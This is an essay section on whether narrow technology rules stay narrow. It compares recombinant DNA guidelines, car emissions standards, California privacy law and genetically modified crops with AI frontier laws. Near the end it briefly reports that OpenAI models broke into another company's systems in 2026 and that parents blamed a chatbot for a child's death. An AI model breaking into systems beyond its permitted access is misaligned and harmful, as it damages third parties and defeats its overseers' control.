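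Gene therapy is the best historical example of the drift Ball predicted for AI, in which a body that oversees a technology ends up overseeing its uses. That drift required an incident and a new use of the technology. The NIH could also revise its own guidelines without asking a legislature, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

### Car emissions

California issued the first American limits on car pollution in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Like a frontier law, the limits regulated a few large manufacturers rather than the millions of people who drove their cars.

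Carmakers opposed California's limits. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, after the carmakers lost, they argued that California was a special case and that no other state needed to follow it. A few years later, when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the carmakers asked for national standards. They could build one car for California and another for the rest of the country, but they did not want to build a different car for every large state. In 1965 Congress let the federal government set standards, and in 1967 it overrode state standards everywhere except California, which could apply for a waiver.

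*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian 1985) uses this episode to explain why industries sometimes ask for federal regulation. Environmentalists were poorly organized in Washington in the mid-1960s, so they could not have pushed these laws through Congress on their own. Carmakers would have preferred no regulation, but once several states were ready to act, the realistic alternative to one federal rule was a series of state rules, each perhaps stricter than the last. A mild federal law that also blocked state rules was the least burdensome option left. The coal industry made a similar calculation in 1967, when it faced local limits on sulfur.

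Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains the federal takeover of pollution law differently. He argues that heavily industrialized states were moving toward regulation anyway, and that federal minimum standards gave them an advantage by imposing costs on the less developed states that competed with them. This explanation fits factories better than cars, because factories can move to a state with weaker rules. For cars, the timing of the industry's change of mind supports Elliott and his coauthors' explanation.

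Congress made the mild federal law much stricter with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent in their 1975 models, using technology they did not yet have. The act also set national air-quality standards that covered pollution from factories and power plants. The Senate passed its version 73 to 0.

Elliott and his coauthors attribute this to a contest between Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution and was expected to run against Nixon for president. Each man did better by proposing a tough bill, even if both would have preferred a deal to stay moderate. A tough bill would win him more credit from voters if his rival proposed a moderate one, and would keep him from looking weak if his rival proposed a tough one. Elliott and his coauthors call this the politicians' dilemma. The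 pressure existed only because voters were paying attention, as millions were after the first Earth Day in April 1970.

It is well documented that state rules led to a federal one, since the industry changed its position when more states threatened to act. It is less certain that the weak federal law led to the strong one, because Earth Day would have put pressure on Congress even if it had not legislated in 1965. But the earlier acts gave legislators an existing program to strengthen. Carmakers had also moved the dispute to Congress. Because the 1967 act had overridden the other states, anyone who wanted cleaner new cars in Pennsylvania had to ask Congress, which then passed the strong law over the carmakers' opposition.

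A federal frontier law could produce the same result. If Congress blocks the states from acting on catastrophic risk, people who want stricter rules will focus on the federal government, and two presidential candidates could compete to propose the stricter law after a bad incident. But the most likely result would be tougher duties for developers, not new rules for employers. Even under the 1970 Clean Air Act, the requirements for carmakers lasted better than the implied restrictions on drivers. The act required cities with very dirty air to reduce traffic if cleaner cars were not enough, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rationing gasoline in Los Angeles. The public was outraged, the agency never carried out the plan, and Congress barred it from imposing surcharges on parking. The standards for carmakers survived, although Congress and the agency postponed the deadlines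 several times.

California's exception has also survived. Engel's *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* describes the later arrangement, which lets other states choose between California's standards and the federal ones. Carmakers had accepted two sets of rules to avoid having fifty, and the stricter set has since spread well beyond California.

### Consumer privacy

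The clearest documented case of a narrow law replacing a broader proposal happened in California in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had paid for a ballot measure that would let people find out what data companies held about them, stop its sale, and sue over any violation. Technology and telecommunications companies feared the measure partly because it would have been hard to amend later without a large majority in the legislature. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw it if the governor signed an acceptable law by the deadline for removing measures from the ballot. Legislators wrote the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week and passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it on the day of the deadline.

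The parties announced the deal, so there is no need to infer a causal link. The act let consumers sue only over data breaches, which made it narrower than the measure on the point that mattered most to companies. It was broader in at least one respect, because it gave consumers a right to have their data deleted.

The campaign continued after the bargain. Companies spent 2019 asking the legislature to weaken the act before it took effect, and Mactaggart responded with another ballot measure, Proposition 24, which passed in November 2020 with 56 percent of the vote. It added a right to correct data and limits on the use of sensitive information, created a privacy agency, and restricted the legislature's power to weaken the law. It also told the agency to write the rules on automated decisions that will take effect in January 2027. A privacy act meant to keep a broader law off the ballot therefore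 contributed indirectly to a use-based rule on AI.

Companies still gained a lasting benefit from the 2018 deal. Proposition 24 did not restore the general right to sue, and Californians still can't sue a company under the act merely for ignoring a request to stop selling their data. A narrow law may therefore keep out the provision its opponents feared most, even if it doesn't stop expansion in general.

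California is also unusual because a rich campaigner can use a ballot measure to go around the legislature, which is why Mactaggart could return. The backers of the vetoed chatbot bill AB 1064 threatened a ballot measure in 2025, and the legislature passed a strict law the next year. Illinois voters can't make ordinary statutes by ballot measure, so a narrow law there faces no such threat.

In early 2021, Virginia passed the Consumer Data Protection Act, which is weaker than California's law. It gives consumers similar rights, but only the attorney general can enforce them, who originally had to give companies 30 days to fix a violation. Reuters reported that year that an Amazon lobbyist had given the bill's sponsor the original draft. By the end of 2024, 18 states besides California had general privacy laws, and most of them followed Virginia's structure.

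In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that would have let consumers sue some large companies. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, objecting to the right to sue and suggesting that Vermont instead adopt Connecticut's law, which belongs to the Virginia family. He used a weaker enacted law as an argument against a broader bill, as the template version of the shield argument predicts.

New York and Illinois have so far made California's frontier law stricter when copying it, whereas most states that copied a privacy law chose a version weaker than California's. One reason may be that privacy laws bind thousands of businesses in every state, which lobby in every capitol for the milder text. Frontier laws bind a handful of developers, which employ hardly any voters outside a few states. Vermont's governor was also choosing between two laws on the same subject, while a frontier law and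 a hiring law cover different subjects.

Not all of the weaker privacy laws have stayed weak. In 2022, businesses could welcome Connecticut's law as a moderate alternative to California's, but in 2025 the state amended it to cover more automated decisions about people.

### Genetically modified crops

The NIH guidelines were designed for laboratories. By the early 1980s, companies wanted to release altered organisms outdoors, beginning with a bacterium meant to protect crops from frost, and critics sued to stop them. Environmental groups wanted a new biotechnology statute, but in 1986 the White House decided against one. Its Coordinated Framework divided oversight among existing agencies by product, with the Department of Agriculture responsible for plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration for food. In principle, a modified tomato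 would be regulated under the same laws as any other tomato.

The European Community chose the opposite approach in 1990. Its directives covered organisms altered by certain techniques, whatever the product, and required official permission before anyone released one. Maize that gained resistance to a weedkiller through gene transfer needed permission, while maize conventionally bred for the same trait did not.

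The American arrangement lasted, although it had problems from the start. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped attending the committee that was supposed to coordinate the agencies. Farmers adopted the new seeds quickly, and more than 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and cotton now come from modified varieties. Congress passed no statute specifically on modified food until 2016, when Vermont's labeling law prompted it to pass the weak national standard described in the discussion of preemption.

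Europe's rules on modified crops expanded. Governments stopped approving new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and by the end of that halt the European Union had added rules on labeling and on tracing ingredients from farm to shop. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing a safety risk, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the directive also covered most crops made with newer gene-editing methods, which its drafters could not have considered. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially there, mainly in Spain.

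The timing suggests that Europe's rules expanded because the public lost trust in food regulators, not because the rules covered a technique rather than products. European officials approved more than a dozen modified organisms under the 1990 directive before the halt. Then, in March 1996, the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, after years of assurances that it was safe. The first large shipments of American modified soybeans arrived later that year, when European shoppers had just learned to distrust food regulators, and supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients. If rules on techniques did tend to expand more than rules on products, supporters of frontier laws would have reason to worry, because training compute describes how a developer made a model, not what anyone does with it.

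The directive still mattered because it gave opponents procedures for contesting individual crops. Each crop needed its own approval, governments voted on it, and a country could invoke a safeguard clause to ban a crop that others had accepted. American opponents had no equivalent procedure, so they had to sue or persuade a state to pass a law, as Vermont eventually did.

SB 53 and the directive have similar triggers but give officials different powers. California does not require frontier models to be approved, so opponents such as a teachers' union have no vote to block or hearing to attend. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closer to the directive because it would let the federal government suspend models, but only over catastrophic risks. Under the European directive, an official could object to a crop over any plausible risk to health or the environment.

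### What made a narrow rule last

The table compares the four American cases on the conditions that might explain why some narrow rules lasted and others did not.

| | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Federal car standards of 1965 | California's 2018 privacy act | US approach to modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long before a broader law | No federal statute on the research followed | 5 years | Just over 2 years | 30 years, and then only a labeling law |
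| Did fear subside? | Yes, within about three years | No, it grew | No | It stayed fairly low for most of the period |
| Did the public trust the experts in charge? | Increasingly | Less and less | There was no expert body | Mostly |
| How organized were supporters of a broader rule? | Weakly | Strongly by 1970 | Strongly, with money and access to the ballot | Weakly until about 2012 |
| Did new harm occur? | Rule-breaking, but no illness | Smog continued | Data breaches continued | One large recall, but no confirmed injuries |

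Fear of recombinant DNA subsided because scientists could test whether it was justified. Most of the concern was about a single laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and laboratories kept using that strain, so each year of experiments without an illness was evidence that the next year's would be safe too. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with one model is much weaker evidence about the next, more capable one, and less reassuring. Public trust in AI also seems to be falling.

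The NIH had to earn the public's trust. LeRoy Walters, who served on its advisory committee, gives several reasons for the arrangement's success in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Researchers knew that breaking the guidelines could lose them their grants. The committee met in public and published its records, and in late 1978 it added more members from outside science. Frontier developers, by contrast, don't depend on government grants, write their own safety frameworks, and may redact what they publish. Illinois's auditors and California's planned verification organizations could eventually earn similar trust, but neither has started work.

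Supporters of a broad DNA law had no large membership behind them. Environmental groups filed lawsuits and some local activists were effective, but no union's members had jobs at stake, and few voters had encountered the technology. Harvard and its allies, who wanted federal law to override local rules, had a paid lobbyist and a newsletter sent to about 75 universities. The balance is different for AI because unions and parents' groups have already won laws on workplaces and chatbots.

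The historical cases suggest that people forgive broken rules more readily than injuries. In September 1977, while the DNA bills were pending, the journal *Science* revealed that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it. The Senate held hearings, but nobody had fallen ill, investigators took no further action, and the bills still did not pass. The large recall in the last column came in 2000, after a modified corn approved only for animal feed was found in taco shells. It did not lead to a new statute either. AI has already had incidents of both kinds. OpenAI models broke into another company's systems in 2026, and parents have blamed a chatbot for a child's death.

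On all four conditions, frontier laws look more like the car standards of 1965 than the NIH guidelines, so they are unlikely to stay as narrow as they are. The comparison is weaker evidence about rules on hiring or lending, because in most of these cases the narrow rule and the broader one dealt with the same harm, while a rule on biological weapons and a rule on job applications have much less in common. The bills of 1977 would have extended the same laboratory precautions to more laboratories, and the 1970 act cut the same exhaust further.

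Gene technology is a closer parallel, and it supports the independence view. A narrow rule was enough while scientists kept recombinant DNA in laboratories. When companies began using it on farms and doctors began using it in patients, new oversight of both uses followed within a few years, even though the laboratory rules had worked well. AI was already in use in offices, in clinics and on children's phones before any state had a frontier law.

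### The problem with famous cases

Historians write about controversies, and these four cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them, so they are a poor guide to how often narrow rules grow into broader ones. Suppose legislatures pass 50 narrow rules on new technologies, and 45 stay much the same while five grow into something broader after a public fight. Someone who takes examples from the famous fights will conclude that narrow rules nearly always grow, although only one in ten did. The bias can also run the other way, since recombinant DNA is famous partly because a widely expected law never came.

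Four cases are also too few to test four conditions. Fear, distrust, organization and new harm tend to rise together, so the table can't show which of them matters. Someone who knew the outcomes could have found other conditions that fit equally well.

US privacy law shows how hard it is to tell whether narrow rules hold off broader ones. In 1987 a newspaper published a list of videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded the next year with a law protecting the privacy of video rental records. It later passed separate privacy laws for drivers' records and children's data online, but it has never passed a general privacy statute. Each narrow law may have used up the outrage that could have produced a broad one, or a broad law might have failed anyway because companies opposed it and the parties could not agree on whether it should override state laws.
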